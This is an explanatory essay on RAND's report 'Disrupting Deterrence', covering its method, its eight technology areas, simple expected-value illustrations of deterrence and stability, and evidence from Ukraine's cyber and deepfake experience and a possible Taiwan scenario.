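# RAND's "Disrupting Deterrence": how emerging technologies could weaken deterrence

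## What is the report, and what does it ask about deterrence?

*Disrupting Deterrence* (2022), a study by the nonprofit research organisation RAND, examines how new technologies could affect the ability of the United States to prevent wars. Michael J. Mazarr, Ashley L. Rhoades and fifteen co-authors wrote it. The team included specialists in deterrence, Russian and Chinese defence policy, and fields such as biotechnology and machine learning. They looked about twenty years ahead at eight areas of technology, from cyberattack to hypersonic missiles. Several of these areas involve artificial intelligence (AI).

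The US Air Force's Strategic Deterrence and Nuclear Integration Office (AF/A10) commissioned the research for fiscal year 2020. It was carried out by RAND Project AIR FORCE, the Department of the Air Force's federally funded research centre. The team shared its results with the department in June 2020, finished the research in September, and issued a draft on 1 October for review by outside experts and Air Force specialists. RAND published the final version in 2022, but the team did not revise the report after Russia invaded Ukraine in February of that year. Most of the US strategy documents it cites date from 2017 to 2019.

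RAND has long studied deterrence. Austin Long's *Deterrence: From Cold War to Long War* (2008), a survey of six decades of RAND's work, traces the organisation to a project that the commander of the Army Air Forces set up at the end of the Second World War to keep the military in touch with the country's scientists. In 1946 the strategist Bernard Brodie, who later joined RAND, wrote that the American military's chief purpose had been to win wars, but that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert" them. Mazarr and colleagues start from a similar idea. Most research on emerging military technology had dealt with how it might change combat. They wanted to know how it might change a government's decision to start a war at all, since a weapon can do either without the other.

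### How deterrence works

Deterrence means discouraging an actor, usually a state, from an unwanted action such as an armed attack. The United States tries to deter Russia from invading the Baltic states, for instance, and North Korea from invading South Korea. Theorists distinguish deterrence from compellence, which means forcing an actor to do something it would otherwise not do.

A defender can try to deter an attack by threatening denial or punishment. Denial means that the attack will fail, typically because strong forces are in its way. Punishment means that the attacker will suffer for the attack, perhaps through nuclear escalation or severe economic sanctions, whether or not the attack succeeds. Mazarr explains the theory at more length in a chapter of *Deterrence in the 21st Century* (Osinga and Sweijs, 2021), where he notes that most classic studies consider denial more reliable.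 Troops in the path of an invasion are visible evidence that the defender values the territory. A threat of punishment is easier to doubt, because the defender may lose its nerve if carrying out the threat could bring further escalation against it.

Deterrence by denial can work even if the defender would lose. Glenn Snyder, an early deterrence theorist, recognised in 1959 that US forces in Europe could not hold territory against a full Soviet assault. They still had deterrent value because they prevented Moscow from seizing territory quickly and easily. Moscow would have needed a larger attack and would have had to kill Americans, risking escalation.

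Extended deterrence, which means deterring an attack on an ally or partner, is harder than deterring an attack on oneself. The defender has to project force over long distances, often into the aggressor's neighbourhood, and convince the aggressor that it will fight for another country. Few aggressors doubt that a country will fight for its own soil, but Cold War strategists argued for decades over whether Washington would "sacrifice New York for Paris". Even the North Atlantic Treaty commits each member only to such action "as it deems necessary", a compromise between European governments that wanted something close to an automatic response and a US Congress that wanted to keep its war powers. Before the invasions of South Korea in 1950 and Kuwait in 1990, the United States made no clear commitment, and both aggressors persuaded themselves that it would not respond decisively. The four contingencies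 that Mazarr and colleagues examine most closely (the Baltic states, South Korea, Taiwan and the South China Sea) are all far from US territory, so extended deterrence matters throughout the study.

Making every commitment explicit has drawbacks. A government that promises to respond must plan and buy forces for the response, and it may alarm a rival that had no intention of attacking. In the chapter for Osinga and Sweijs, Mazarr argues that successful policies almost always combine threats with some reassurance, since a state that feels cornered may see war as its only way out.

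General deterrence is the standing effort to prevent attacks over years or decades, such as the American promise to defend Western Europe throughout the Cold War. Immediate deterrence is the attempt to stop a particular attack that seems close, as during the crises over Berlin. Immediate deterrence is usually harder, because by then the aggressor's leaders may have committed themselves too far to back down. "Disrupting Deterrence" concentrates on general deterrence, and in particular on whether technology could gradually make a potential aggressor more confident that it would get what it wants or escape punishment. It does not exclude effects in a specific crisis.

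"Disrupting Deterrence" covers far more than nuclear weapons, though the word "strategic" in its title and the name of the sponsoring office may suggest a nuclear focus. It draws on official US strategy documents to list what the country seeks to deter, including conventional attacks on the United States and its allies, attacks on the American homeland, the spread and use of nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and attacks on satellites and other space infrastructure. Major aggression was the most consistent concern across the documents, but the report suggests that the most important lesson may be the growing significance of the gray zone, meaning hostile or coercive action below the threshold of armed conflict. Deterrence is awkward to apply there because an aggressor can take many small steps, none of which would justify a major response, and a defender's position erodes if it lets each one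 pass.

In all these settings, what the potential aggressor believes matters more than what the defender can actually do. Mazarr and colleagues write that deterrence "hinges entirely on perceptions" and conclude that a technology that shifts the military balance will not affect deterrence to the same degree unless decision-makers notice the shift. Conversely, if Chinese leaders wrongly believed that a new American system was decisive, it would still strengthen deterrence, provided it did not look like a threat to their homeland or preparation for a first strike.

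Aggressors have often acted on mistaken beliefs. Japan's leaders convinced themselves in 1941 that they could win a war against the United States. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow, whose work the report uses heavily, studied crises in which one state deliberately challenged another's commitment. He found that most challengers had no good evidence that the defender's resolve was weak. They thought they saw a vulnerable commitment, and more often than not they were wrong. Later scholars have questioned this and put more weight on the defender's credibility. Before the Falklands War, for example, Argentine leaders concluded from other events that Britain would not fight. Both accounts hold that aggressors act on their beliefs, but they disagree about how closely those beliefs follow the defender's conduct, which matters greatly to anyone trying to influence them.

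This kind of error is easy to make about AI, because outsiders find it hard to judge what a rival's software can do. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), a RAND paper by Andrew Lohn and Edward Geist (later a co-author of *Disrupting Deterrence*), drew on workshops with AI and nuclear specialists. It concluded that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what adversaries think it can do as on its real abilities. Its example was the ability to locate and target every nuclear launcher an enemy has. This is extremely difficult, but it would be so valuable that states might pursue it anyway and alarm their rivals by trying.

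### Effectiveness and stability

Mazarr and colleagues judge a deterrent relationship by two standards. Effectiveness is the degree to which a potential aggressor believes the threat and decides not to attack. Stability is the absence of pressure on either side to strike first or escalate. Two small calculations, which are not from the report, illustrate why a relationship can meet one standard and fail the other.

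Take effectiveness first. Suppose that an aggressor would gain 100 from a successful attack and lose 150 from a failed one, and that leaving things as they are is worth 0. If its leaders put the chance of success at *p*, they value the attack at

100*p* − 150(1 − *p*),

which is above zero only if *p* exceeds 0.6. Leaders who believe their chance is 0.4 expect a loss of 50 and stay at home. Now let a new technology persuade them that the chance is 0.7. The expected result becomes a gain of 25, and they attack. Deterrence has failed, and it fails in exactly the same way if the belief is false and the real chance is still 0.4. The defender would then probably win a war that it had hoped to prevent.

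Denial lowers *p* in this calculation, while punishment increases the loss from failure. If that loss were 400 instead of 150, the leaders would need a chance of success above 0.8. The aggressor's motives affect how its leaders value doing nothing. If they expect to lose 75 through inaction, because they fear that their country or regime is in decline, the threshold drops from 0.6 to 0.3. Leaders who see a 0.4 chance of success will then attack even without new technology. Japan was roughly in this position in 1941, since its leaders thought they faced national ruin if they held back.

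Stability concerns a different danger, a war that neither side wants. Suppose that for each of two rivals, peace is worth 0, striking first is worth −40, and being struck first is worth −100. If both were sure of peace, neither would attack. But if one side thinks the chance of being attacked is *q*, it expects −100*q* from waiting and −40 from striking, so it strikes if *q* is above 0.4. If both sides then acquire weapons that increase the advantage of striking first, so that striking first is worth −20 and being struck first is worth −200, the threshold falls to 0.1. Each side would now strike at a level of suspicion that it would have tolerated before, and each has more reason to be suspicious because it knows the other is under the same pressure.

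In this second example, fear of the other side's weapons drives the attack, even though neither side has become more ambitious or begun to doubt the other's threats. A second-strike capability, the ability to absorb an attack and still retaliate, removes much of the pressure to strike first because the side that does so suffers heavily too. If striking first were worth −90 and being struck first −100, a government would gain by striking first only if it put the chance of being attacked above 0.9.

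Some technologies could do both kinds of damage, while others could do only one. A weapon that allowed a crippling attack without warning would raise an aggressor's hopes of success and give both sides a reason to strike first. Mazarr and colleagues point out that a slowly growing technical advantage, however, might undermine confidence in American threats without creating any rush to strike. They focused first and mainly on effectiveness because it is the main aim of US deterrence policy. In their example, military uses of AI allow Russia to stage a crippling attack on the Baltic states at short notice, an ability that would weaken US and NATO threats.

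Real governments do not have precise numbers for any of this, so the sums above help distinguish the two mechanisms but cannot measure either one in an actual crisis. "Disrupting Deterrence" concludes that formal modelling would be of little help because the variables are too numerous and ill-defined, and some are inherently abstract.

### AI and the limits of the claims

AI is not one of the eight technology areas, although Mazarr and colleagues call it central to any assessment of the military and social effects of new technology. They don't treat it as a separate area because it is a broad field containing many different technologies, and it gains significance in specific applications. They instead discuss it as part of decision support systems (software that helps people decide or takes over part of the decision), forged video and audio, data analysis for targeting, and drones that can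 act with little or no human direction.

There is a good case for treating AI's applications separately. An adversary's leaders react to specific applications rather than to AI in general, such as a warning system that may misread an exercise as an attack or a swarm of drones that may get through their defences, and each affects deterrence differently. But a reader who wants to know what AI as a whole does to deterrence has to assemble the answer from several parts of the study, and an advance in AI that improved many of the applications at once would have no obvious place in the list. "Disrupting Deterrence" partly addresses this by also examining technologies in combination, many of which it says depend critically on AI.

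"Disrupting Deterrence" says that the link it draws between technology and deterrence ultimately rests on subjective judgement, which RAND's researchers tried to make as rigorous as possible. It does not estimate how likely the effects are, rank them by importance, or claim to cover them all. The list of eight technologies is not meant to be complete either, and the twenty-year horizon reflects an interest in long-term questions more than a date by which anything should happen. The published volume is a fairly short summary. The full assessments of the individual technologies are in a companion volume that RAND has not published, so outsiders cannot check the detailed technical reasoning.

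These limits affect how to read the word "could", which appears throughout the study. When Mazarr and colleagues write that a technology could undermine deterrence, they mean that they have found a plausible route from the technology to an attack. In terms of the first calculation, they identify what might raise an aggressor's estimate of its chances, but they do not say whether it would rise from 0.4 to 0.7 or only to 0.45, which would still be too low for the aggressor to attack.

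## How did the authors reach their judgements?

Mazarr and colleagues chose which technologies to study by a vote within the project team. To judge how those technologies could affect a government's decision about war, they split the team into four groups and gave them criteria taken largely from RAND's earlier work.

### From 48 technologies to eight

The team began by brainstorming candidates such as cyber weapons, hypersonic missiles and swarms of drones, then searched US government lists of critical and export-controlled technologies. Such lists favour technologies that officials already consider important. Five years earlier, for example, they would not have included deepfakes (video, images or audio forged with AI), which did not yet exist in their modern form. The researchers therefore added forecasts, including those of the World Economic Forum and the US National Intelligence Council,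 as well as academic work on technology and deterrence and a survey of Chinese and Russian military writing.

This gave them 48 candidate technologies, from 5G networks to virtual reality. Many overlapped, with separate entries for AI, machine learning, autonomy, robotics and swarming vehicles, and for lasers and directed energy.

Each team member then chose the eight technologies that seemed most important to deterrence, ranked them and gave reasons. They had four questions to consider:

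- Would the technology matter within about twenty years?
- Did a large literature on its military effects already exist?
- Were countermeasures readily available?
- Could it make new and destabilising operations possible, such as seizing territory before the United States could respond?

It is unclear whether a large literature counted for or against a technology. The team added up the votes, used the rankings and reasons to break ties, and merged some entries to form eight distinct areas. Mazarr and colleagues do not publish the vote counts, so readers cannot tell how close the result was or whether overlapping entries split the vote.

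Researchers then defined the technology in each area, described its current state, projected its military uses in the near and longer term, and suggested how it might affect deterrence. The table summarises how mature they judged each area to be in 2020.

| Technology area | Maturity in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Advanced cyber and electronic warfare | Already able to disrupt critical networks |
| Biotechnology | Common in medicine, farming and industry; military biosensors still too large and fragile |
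| Decision support systems | Useful for sorting and analysing data; automated strategic decisions a distant possibility |
| Directed energy | Some success with microwave weapons; lasers too weak against hardened military targets |
| Hypersonic systems | Mostly in development; Russia claimed a deployable glide vehicle in late 2019 |
| Information and perception manipulation | Faked phone calls and emails widespread; deepfakes improving |
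| Quantum information and sensing | Some clocks and sensors in small-scale use; computing highly experimental |
| Robotics and semi-autonomous systems | Military drones common, but most could do little on their own beyond following set routes |

The areas differ greatly in breadth. Biotechnology covers a large part of modern biology, while hypersonic systems are one class of weapon. Mazarr and colleagues argue that this does no harm because they assessed each area against the criteria for deterrence, not against the other areas. That is mostly fair, but they later single out hypersonic and automated response systems as particular risks to stability, which is a kind of comparison. A broad area is also more likely to appear in the results, since at least one of its many applications will probably meet some criterion.

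### Sixteen criteria and four lenses

The criteria for effectiveness came mainly from an earlier RAND project. Mazarr, Chan and Demus (2018), in *What deters and why*, had used a survey of research and several case studies to identify what makes a deterrent threat work. They arrived at twelve variables under three headings: the aggressor's motivation, the clarity of the defender's commitments, and the credibility of its threats. From these foundations the team behind the new study derived nine ways in which a technology could harm effectiveness. It could:

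- shift the strategic balance so that a potential attacker feels an urgent need to go to war
- change the wider standing of the major powers, or what they expect it to become
- offer a way to attack that is so decisive and cheap that it transforms the costs and benefits of war
- have military effects that make a specific deterrent threat less credible
- allow a regional aggressor to paralyse the response of a distant ally
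- allow it to achieve local military goals very quickly
- provide tools for aggression short of large-scale force, especially where the United States and the victim might disagree about how to respond
- change the interests at stake so that a decisive response seems less likely or less worthwhile
- alter domestic politics in a way that pushes a government towards aggression, however strong deterrence is

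For stability, the team drew on RAND's studies of escalation and on academic research. It asked whether a technology could:

- make a successful first strike possible and so weaken second-strike capability
- tilt the balance between offence and defence in a destabilising direction
- create seemingly cost-free routes to aggression
- suggest that one side wants to overthrow or destroy the other's regime
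- destroy both sides' acceptance of the status quo
- lead allies or proxies to start a dangerous crisis, deliberately or not
- depend on scarce resources that states might fight over

Both lists include lowering the cost of aggression, as Mazarr and colleagues acknowledge, so there are fifteen separate criteria. None of the nine for effectiveness covers how clear the defender's commitments are, although four of the twelve original variables do. This gap is surprising in a study that covers deepfakes, because a convincing forged video of a president disowning an ally could make a commitment unclear in a crisis.

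Four teams then examined the technologies, each through a different "lens". One looked at the credibility of deterrent threats and another at stability. A third studied how Russia and China think about deterrence and about these technologies. The fourth examined combinations of technologies, because research on past wars suggested that a single new technology rarely decides the outcome. The specialists on each technology wrote a memo for every team. After the teams wrote up their analyses, the researchers compared the conclusions and looked for common themes.

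The combinations team was meant to assess how deploying one technology would affect the need for others later on, but it did not do so, and it analysed each combination in isolation. This is a significant omission in a study that looks twenty years ahead, because rivals will respond to each other's weapons throughout that period.

The teams looked for five kinds of evidence that a technology could affect deterrence:

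- a straightforward effect, such as a missile that makes certain targets vulnerable
- a pattern that recurred across several technologies or several forms of deterrence
- a potentially dramatic effect, such as paralysing the defender
- a historical or current example of the technology having the effect
- signs that Russia or China intended to exploit it

These reasons are not equally strong. Actual examples and rivals' plans are evidence from outside the project, while a recurring pattern may only reflect assumptions the analysts share. If a possible effect would be dramatic, that is a reason to take it seriously, but it isn't evidence about whether the effect would occur.

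### Directed energy: a worked example

Directed-energy weapons, such as lasers, microwave weapons and particle beams, damage a target with electromagnetic waves or high-speed particles. They act almost instantly, need virtually no ammunition and cost very little per shot. But clouds and turbulent air interfere with lasers. Even a fairly low-power laser also needs a lot of energy, which is limited even on a warship.

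Mazarr and colleagues use these weapons to illustrate how a technology might favour the defender. If the defender can use them against satellites and other military systems, the attacker's aircraft, long-range weapons and surveillance become much less effective. The attacker then has to rely on ground attacks, which may bring heavy losses, and knows less about where the defender's forces are. This should strengthen deterrence, at least until the attacker develops countermeasures.

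The study does not apply its criteria to this example, but they suggest that the weapon's effect would depend on who had it. If the defender has it, a quick local victory becomes harder and the threat of denial more credible. If the aggressor has it, it could help to paralyse a distant ally's response. American forces coming to Taiwan's aid would have to cross an ocean and rely heavily on satellites and aircraft, so a weapon that made air and space dangerous could harm them more than China, even though they would be defending Taiwan. Mazarr and colleagues report that China and Russia were in the late stages of developing ground-based lasers for use against satellites in low orbit.

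The stability criteria also support conflicting judgements about lasers. Lasers that disable satellites favour the side that fires first, because a government that waits may be unable to see the next attack. Lasers that shoot down missiles help the defence, but if they could stop a retaliatory strike, they would weaken the other side's second-strike capability. The criteria help identify these effects, but they include no rule for weighing a stronger local defence against a greater incentive to strike first.

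Mazarr and colleagues set out their findings in four tables of effects. Directed energy appears in none of them, although each of the other seven areas appears in at least one. They do not explain why. Immaturity cannot be the whole reason, because they include quantum technology as a longer-term concern while describing its military effects as more theoretical than those of many other areas. Perhaps directed energy was left out because the tables mostly list dangers, and the team's main example of its effects was a benefit. If so, the tables are gloomier than the analysis behind them.

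The RAND team expected drone defence to be one of the near-term uses of lasers. In 2025 Israel disclosed that its forces had shot down drones with prototype laser weapons during the war that began in October 2023.

### Biotechnology, quantum technology and codebreaking

In 2020 the team expected biotechnology's near-term military uses to include sensors for harmful substances, better treatment of wounds and new materials, but warned that the field was moving too fast for accurate forecasts. AI has since become an important design tool in biology. In 2025 researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used it to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the viruses worked.

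Quantum computing has not yet become the threat to encryption that many people feared. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that are very hard for ordinary computers, but a powerful enough quantum computer could solve some of them. Mazarr and colleagues cited an estimate that building a large, reliable machine would take eight to ten years once a design was final, and no such design existed. In autumn 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) still described the danger as a future one. Its *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) describes traditional encryption as protecting networks today, and a separate NSA announcement (2026) calls quantum computing an emerging threat.

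AI has meanwhile exposed weaknesses in encryption without a quantum computer. On 5 December 2026, the AI developers Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found flaws in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and are not publishing their methods.

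Three days earlier, the NSA (2026) had advised operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. In *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the blogger Michael Tsai (2026) quotes a passage in which the agency lists the companies' discoveries "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing", so it treats them as a separate threat. The agency also warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later.

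This reveals a weakness in how the RAND study divided up its subject, though it doesn't show that any state can now read American military communications. A government that could read or forge an enemy's messages might be able to paralyse the enemy's response, whatever kind of computer had broken the code. Cryptography and AI each had an entry among the 48 candidates. After the vote, codebreaking remained in the study only as an application of quantum technology, which the team thought would contribute little to combat operations in the following decade.

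It would be unfair to expect researchers in 2020 to have predicted what AI would do in 2026, and they never claimed their list was complete. But they could have started from the effect and asked what would happen to deterrence if encryption failed, without having to guess the cause.

### Weighing the method

The same people chose the technologies and judged them. They voted for the ones they thought most important to deterrence, so their finding that these technologies have significant implications for deterrence is unsurprising. This objection applies less to their narrower conclusions. For instance, they decided that the technologies were unlikely to weaken deterrence much in Europe or Korea, which one wouldn't expect from researchers trying to justify their selection.

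The four teams all worked from the same technology studies, so their agreement is also weaker support than it may seem. Michael Horowitz and Karl Mueller provided some check by reviewing a draft, but Mueller had co-written the RAND book on escalation that the paper cites as a leading source for its stability criteria.

A bigger problem is that readers cannot see how the team applied the criteria. Eight technology areas and sixteen criteria make 128 possible judgements, and Mazarr and colleagues publish no scores for any of them. Their tables list five effects on credibility and six on stability instead of the sixteen criteria, and no row matches the criterion about scarce resources. Readers cannot check the technology studies either, because they are unpublished.

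It is also unclear how the effects combine. Mazarr and colleagues write that meeting one criterion would probably not be enough to undermine deterrence. They say they had to identify "tipping points" at which several effects together could influence a decision to attack, but they never specify one. Their method provides no way to decide whether a technology that helps an aggressor slightly in six ways is worse than one that gives it a single overwhelming advantage.

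They reply that the variables are too numerous and ill-defined for formal models. Statistical studies of deterrence can test only a few fairly simple factors, and they need a historical record. *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War*, for example, tests hypotheses on 58 historical cases and finds that deterrence is stronger when the defender can deny the attacker a quick and decisive victory. RAND's *Deterring Russia and Iran* uses quantitative analysis and a case study of Ukraine to assess established policies such as stationing troops abroad and holding exercises. There is no comparable record for eight emerging technologies and their combinations over the next twenty years, but structured judgement can still identify a danger that deserves attention.

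I find no fault with this as an answer to people who want a formal model.

It is a less convincing reply to the other complaints, because the team would not have needed a model to publish its vote counts and its 128 judgements with a sentence of reasoning for each.

Other researchers have organised expert judgement differently. The Center for Global Security Research (CGSR) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory drew its 2021 paper on emerging technologies from an annotated bibliography, and a decade of workshops shaped its approach. *Shifting sands of strategic stability* (2022), from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), follows technologies through production, proliferation, deployment and employment, which makes it harder to overlook whether a state could build and field a weapon at all.

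Technical analysis of a specific system can go further and calculate a tipping point. In an invented example, a laser protecting an air base from drones has a range of 3 kilometres, takes five seconds to destroy a drone and needs one more second to aim at the next. Drones flying at 50 metres per second take 60 seconds to cover that distance, so the laser can destroy ten. If thirty arrive together, twenty get through. If haze cuts the range to 1 kilometre, the laser has only 20 seconds and destroys three. With measured figures, an engineer could work out how large an attack the base could survive. The calculation would not show whether an aggressor's leaders knew the answer, or whether they would go to war because of it.

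Wargames are better suited to questions about decisions. Players act as rival governments or commanders and respond to each other's moves, so observers can see when a player misreads a signal or uses a weapon in an unexpected way. Mazarr and colleagues recommend wargames and exercises to test how combinations of technologies might affect American forces, and RAND had already published a wargame on automated systems in 2020. But the players are not the leaders who would make the real decisions, and a handful of games cannot establish how likely any outcome is.

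## When could technology persuade an aggressor that an attack will succeed?

Mazarr and colleagues conclude that individual technologies usually enable a failure of deterrence rather than cause it. The danger grows when an ambitious government combines several technologies in one plan and comes to believe that the plan offers a quick, easy victory.

### Why one technology is rarely enough

New technology, such as better missiles, is unlikely on its own to persuade leaders to attack, mainly because war is a political choice. Lebow wrote that "wars rarely start because one side believes it has a military advantage". Leaders fight when they think that only force will get them something important.

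Technical advantages also tend to be brief, because rivals copy a new weapon or find a way to counter it. If both sides acquire stealthier missiles, for instance, the attacker can more easily hit the defender's command posts, but the defender can more easily hit the armoured columns and supply centres that the attack depends on. Some weapons are too expensive to field in large numbers, and others have never been used in battle, so nobody knows how well they work. That uncertainty can also encourage an attack, because an aggressor can easily believe that an untested weapon will work as well as it hopes.

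Germany's invasion of France illustrates the argument. In autumn 1939 many German generals opposed an attack because they expected a stalemate with heavy losses. They became more confident in early 1940, after the army adopted a plan to send its armoured divisions through the Ardennes forest. Germany's tanks had changed little since the autumn, but the army had found a better way to use them.

The RAND team also informally asked RAND's historians and political scientists for counterexamples. None could recall a case in which one technology, or a group of technologies, had caused deterrence to fail on its own. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Mazarr and colleagues do not report how many people they asked or which wars those people considered. The words "on its own" also make the claim very hard to refute, because nearly every war has a political motive. A government that had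 wanted a war for years, and attacked as soon as it had the right weapons, would not count as a counterexample. The answer also covers both single technologies and groups of them, so it gives no special support to the idea that combinations are more dangerous. That idea rests mainly on historical research into why armies win, such as military analyst Stephen Biddle's.

The British think tank Council on Geostrategy reached a similar conclusion about the great powers in *Emerging disruptive technologies*. The paper argues that a technological edge alone probably won't tempt them into open conflict in the short or medium term, because the edge wouldn't last and nuclear escalation would remain possible.

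### Five routes and three combinations

Mazarr and colleagues identify five main ways in which technology could make American threats less credible.

| Possible effect | Technologies involved |
|---|---|
| Gain a decisive advantage through speed | Cyberattack, decision support systems, hypersonic weapons, AI-enabled drones; quantum technology later |
| Blind the defender | Cyberattack, false signals and deepfakes, hypersonic strikes on key sites, drone swarms; quantum technology later |
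| See almost everything on the battlefield | Long-endurance drones, data from connected devices, commercial imagery, biological sensors |
| Manipulate opinion and national will | Information manipulation, biotechnology |
| Strengthen aggression short of war | Cyberattack, information manipulation, drones, gradual use of biotechnology |

Technology weakens deterrence by denial when it lets an aggressor attack faster, blind the defender or see the battlefield more clearly. Manipulating public opinion weakens the defender's will to respond at all. In the gray zone, short of open war, an aggressor may not need to defeat anyone. Some of these claims are better supported than others. For example, Mazarr and colleagues do not explain how biotechnology would shift public opinion.

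They then describe three technology combinations, which they chose as the likeliest and most dangerous of a nearly limitless number:

- An **information-centric combination** uses cyberattack, jamming, false information and drones carrying electronic weapons to paralyse the defender's response.
- A **battlefield strike complex** uses drones and other sensors to find the enemy's forces, software to choose targets, and fast, precise weapons to destroy those forces at the outset.
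- A **strategic strike complex** attacks the enemy's homeland from the first moments of war with long-range drones, missiles, cyberattacks and possibly biological agents.

"Disrupting Deterrence" ranks paralysis as the most significant effect on credibility. Paralysis is central to Chinese military doctrine, in which system destruction warfare means defeating an enemy by disabling the networks that hold its forces together. Russian and French planners have a similar interest. The French call a sudden crippling shock *foudroyance*, which is meant to break the enemy's rhythm and leave it unable to keep up, without having to destroy everything.

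### How an attack on networks might look from Beijing

The published study contains no detailed scenario for Taiwan, but its findings suggest how Chinese leaders might come to expect success:

1. Before the war, Chinese hackers gain access to Taiwanese and American networks and wait. This part is already more than a hypothesis. In February 2024 US agencies reported that a Chinese group had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years.
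2. The war opens with cyberattacks, jamming and strikes on satellites and command posts. Many of Taiwan's units survive, but they lose contact with their commanders and do not know where the main landing will be.
3. Similar attacks disrupt the bases, ports and satellites that the United States needs to move forces across the Pacific. Forged messages and videos add hours or days of doubt about what is happening.
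4. Chinese troops land and take key positions before Taiwan can organise its defence or American forces arrive in strength.
5. Washington now has to decide whether to reverse a conquest, which is harder than preventing one, and Beijing expects it to hold back.

The last four steps all have to succeed. Suppose Chinese leaders think each has a 0.8 chance if the previous ones have worked. The chance that all four succeed is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41. If they raise each estimate to 0.9, the combined chance rises to about 0.66, above the 0.6 threshold in the earlier example of an aggressor's choice. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a little overconfidence at every step can make an unattractive plan seem worth attempting.

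American planners take seriously the possibility that a war would open with an attack on command and control. The Council on Geostrategy paper cites the defence analyst Chris Dougherty, who found that wargames of conflict with Russia or China repeatedly begin this way. But even if Chinese officers believed firmly that system destruction warfare would win a war, their political leaders might still think the risks of starting one were too high.

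### Four contingencies

Mazarr and colleagues applied their analysis to four possible attacks. They judged that emerging technologies would have a minimal effect on deterrence in South Korea and a minimal to moderate effect in the Baltic states, where the main concern was gray-zone harassment. They judged the effect potentially significant for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan or seizure of the South China Sea.

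"Disrupting Deterrence" gives several reasons for distinguishing China from Russia and North Korea. China seemed more willing to use force over its claims than Russia was over the Baltics or North Korea was over reunification. It was also investing far more in the technologies and had declared its intention to combine them for decisive effect. In Korea, the report judged that the North's nuclear weapons mattered more than any new technology. Geography and alliances also matter, because South Korea and the Baltic states are treaty allies with American or other NATO troops on their soil, while the China scenarios give Beijing more room to seize territory quickly and present the result as settled.

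RAND's later study of deterring Russia and Iran offers some support for the argument about allied troops. Experts at its roundtables considered troops stationed abroad the most important signal of American commitment. The existing research suggested that such forces help in a crisis, but findings about their effect on general deterrence were mixed.

The argument about treaties fits Taiwan better than the South China Sea. The Philippines, whose claims there conflict with China's, has had a defence treaty with the United States since 1951, so an attack on a Philippine ship or outpost would test a formal commitment. The main difficulty there may be that China can advance in steps too small to clearly trigger the treaty.

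More recent evidence supports the focus on China but does not suggest that war is close. In 2024 China reorganised its military's space, cyber and network units and created an Information Support Force to run its information networks. In its annual report on China's military, published in December 2025, the Pentagon concluded that China expected to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. But in March 2026 US intelligence agencies assessed that Chinese leaders did not currently plan to invade in 2027. This fits RAND's view that capability alone does not lead a state to attack.

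### Ukraine: a war that began with a cyberattack

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a failure of deterrence, but it does not disprove the judgement about the Baltics. US strategy documents listed deterring Russian aggression against Ukraine as an aim, but Ukraine had no alliance treaty and no American combat troops to defend it. Mazarr and colleagues did not assess a Russian invasion of Ukraine.

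Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine fits the account of wishful thinking in "Disrupting Deterrence". Russia landed airborne troops near Kyiv on the first day and sent columns straight towards the capital, which suggests that its leaders expected Ukraine to collapse quickly. Many foreign analysts wrongly expected this too. But there is little sign that new technology led Russian leaders to expect it. They seem to have misjudged Ukraine's will to fight more than the power of any weapon.

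The war is a better test of whether a network attack can paralyse a defender. About an hour before Russian ground forces crossed the border, hackers from Russian military intelligence attacked Viasat, a satellite communications company that the Ukrainian government and military used. They broke into the system that managed its modems and overwrote the modems' memory. The attack disabled about 40,000 modems across Europe, according to *Rethinking Satellite Cybersecurity* (2023), and disrupted wind turbines in Germany.

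Ukraine recovered quickly. Kott, Dubynskyi and colleagues (2024) report in *Russian Cyber Onslaught was Blunted by Ukrainian Cyber Resilience, not Merely Security* that terminals for Starlink, a rival satellite service, began to arrive four days later. The telecoms company Ukrtelecom lost 87 percent of its network capacity in another attack in March 2022 but restored full service within 15 hours. Kyivstar, a larger operator, needed about a week to recover from an attack in December 2023. Ukraine also had hundreds of separate internet and mobile providers, let customers switch between networks, and moved important government data to servers abroad.

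Experts disagree about how much the Viasat attack mattered. In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, Bateman (2022) reports that a senior Ukrainian official first described a huge loss of communications and later said there was no information that military communications had suffered. Bateman concludes that cyberattacks may have helped the initial invasion modestly but did negligible damage afterwards. Ordinary radio jamming gave Russian forces a clearer advantage around Kyiv.

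Researchers also disagree about why the attacks achieved so little. Kott and colleagues, who include a Ukrainian official and US Army researchers, mainly credit rapid recovery. *Cyber War and Ukraine*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts more weight on prevention and names better-than-expected defences as the primary reason. Bateman adds that Russia lacked the capacity to keep up intense attacks for more than a few weeks. These explanations are compatible, but they lead to different predictions about China. A larger and better-prepared attacker could overcome a shortage of capacity but would still find it hard to paralyse a defender that recovers in hours.

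Taiwan might find recovery harder than Ukraine did. Ukraine could bring in equipment by land from friendly countries, while Taiwan is an island that China could blockade. In February 2023 the two undersea cables to Taiwan's Matsu Islands broke, and residents had very slow internet for about 50 days. Taiwanese officials blamed Chinese ships. Bateman also notes that Western technology companies might be less willing or less able to help Taiwan. But China's cyber forces have carried out far fewer destructive attacks than Russia's and could bungle their first large one.

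AI makes the evidence from 2022 a less reliable guide. If AI agents can find flaws and write attack code, a government may need fewer skilled people to sustain a campaign. Defenders can use similar tools to find and repair the same flaws. It isn't clear which side will benefit more in the opening days of a war, and that uncertainty could encourage an optimistic aggressor.

### Deepfakes in wartime

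The best-known deepfake of the war failed. In March 2022 hackers used a Ukrainian television station's website to post a forged video of President Volodymyr Zelensky telling his soldiers to surrender. The forgery was crude, the government had already warned people to expect one, and Zelensky quickly replied with a genuine video. He needed working networks to do that, so a deepfake might work better alongside a successful attack on communications.

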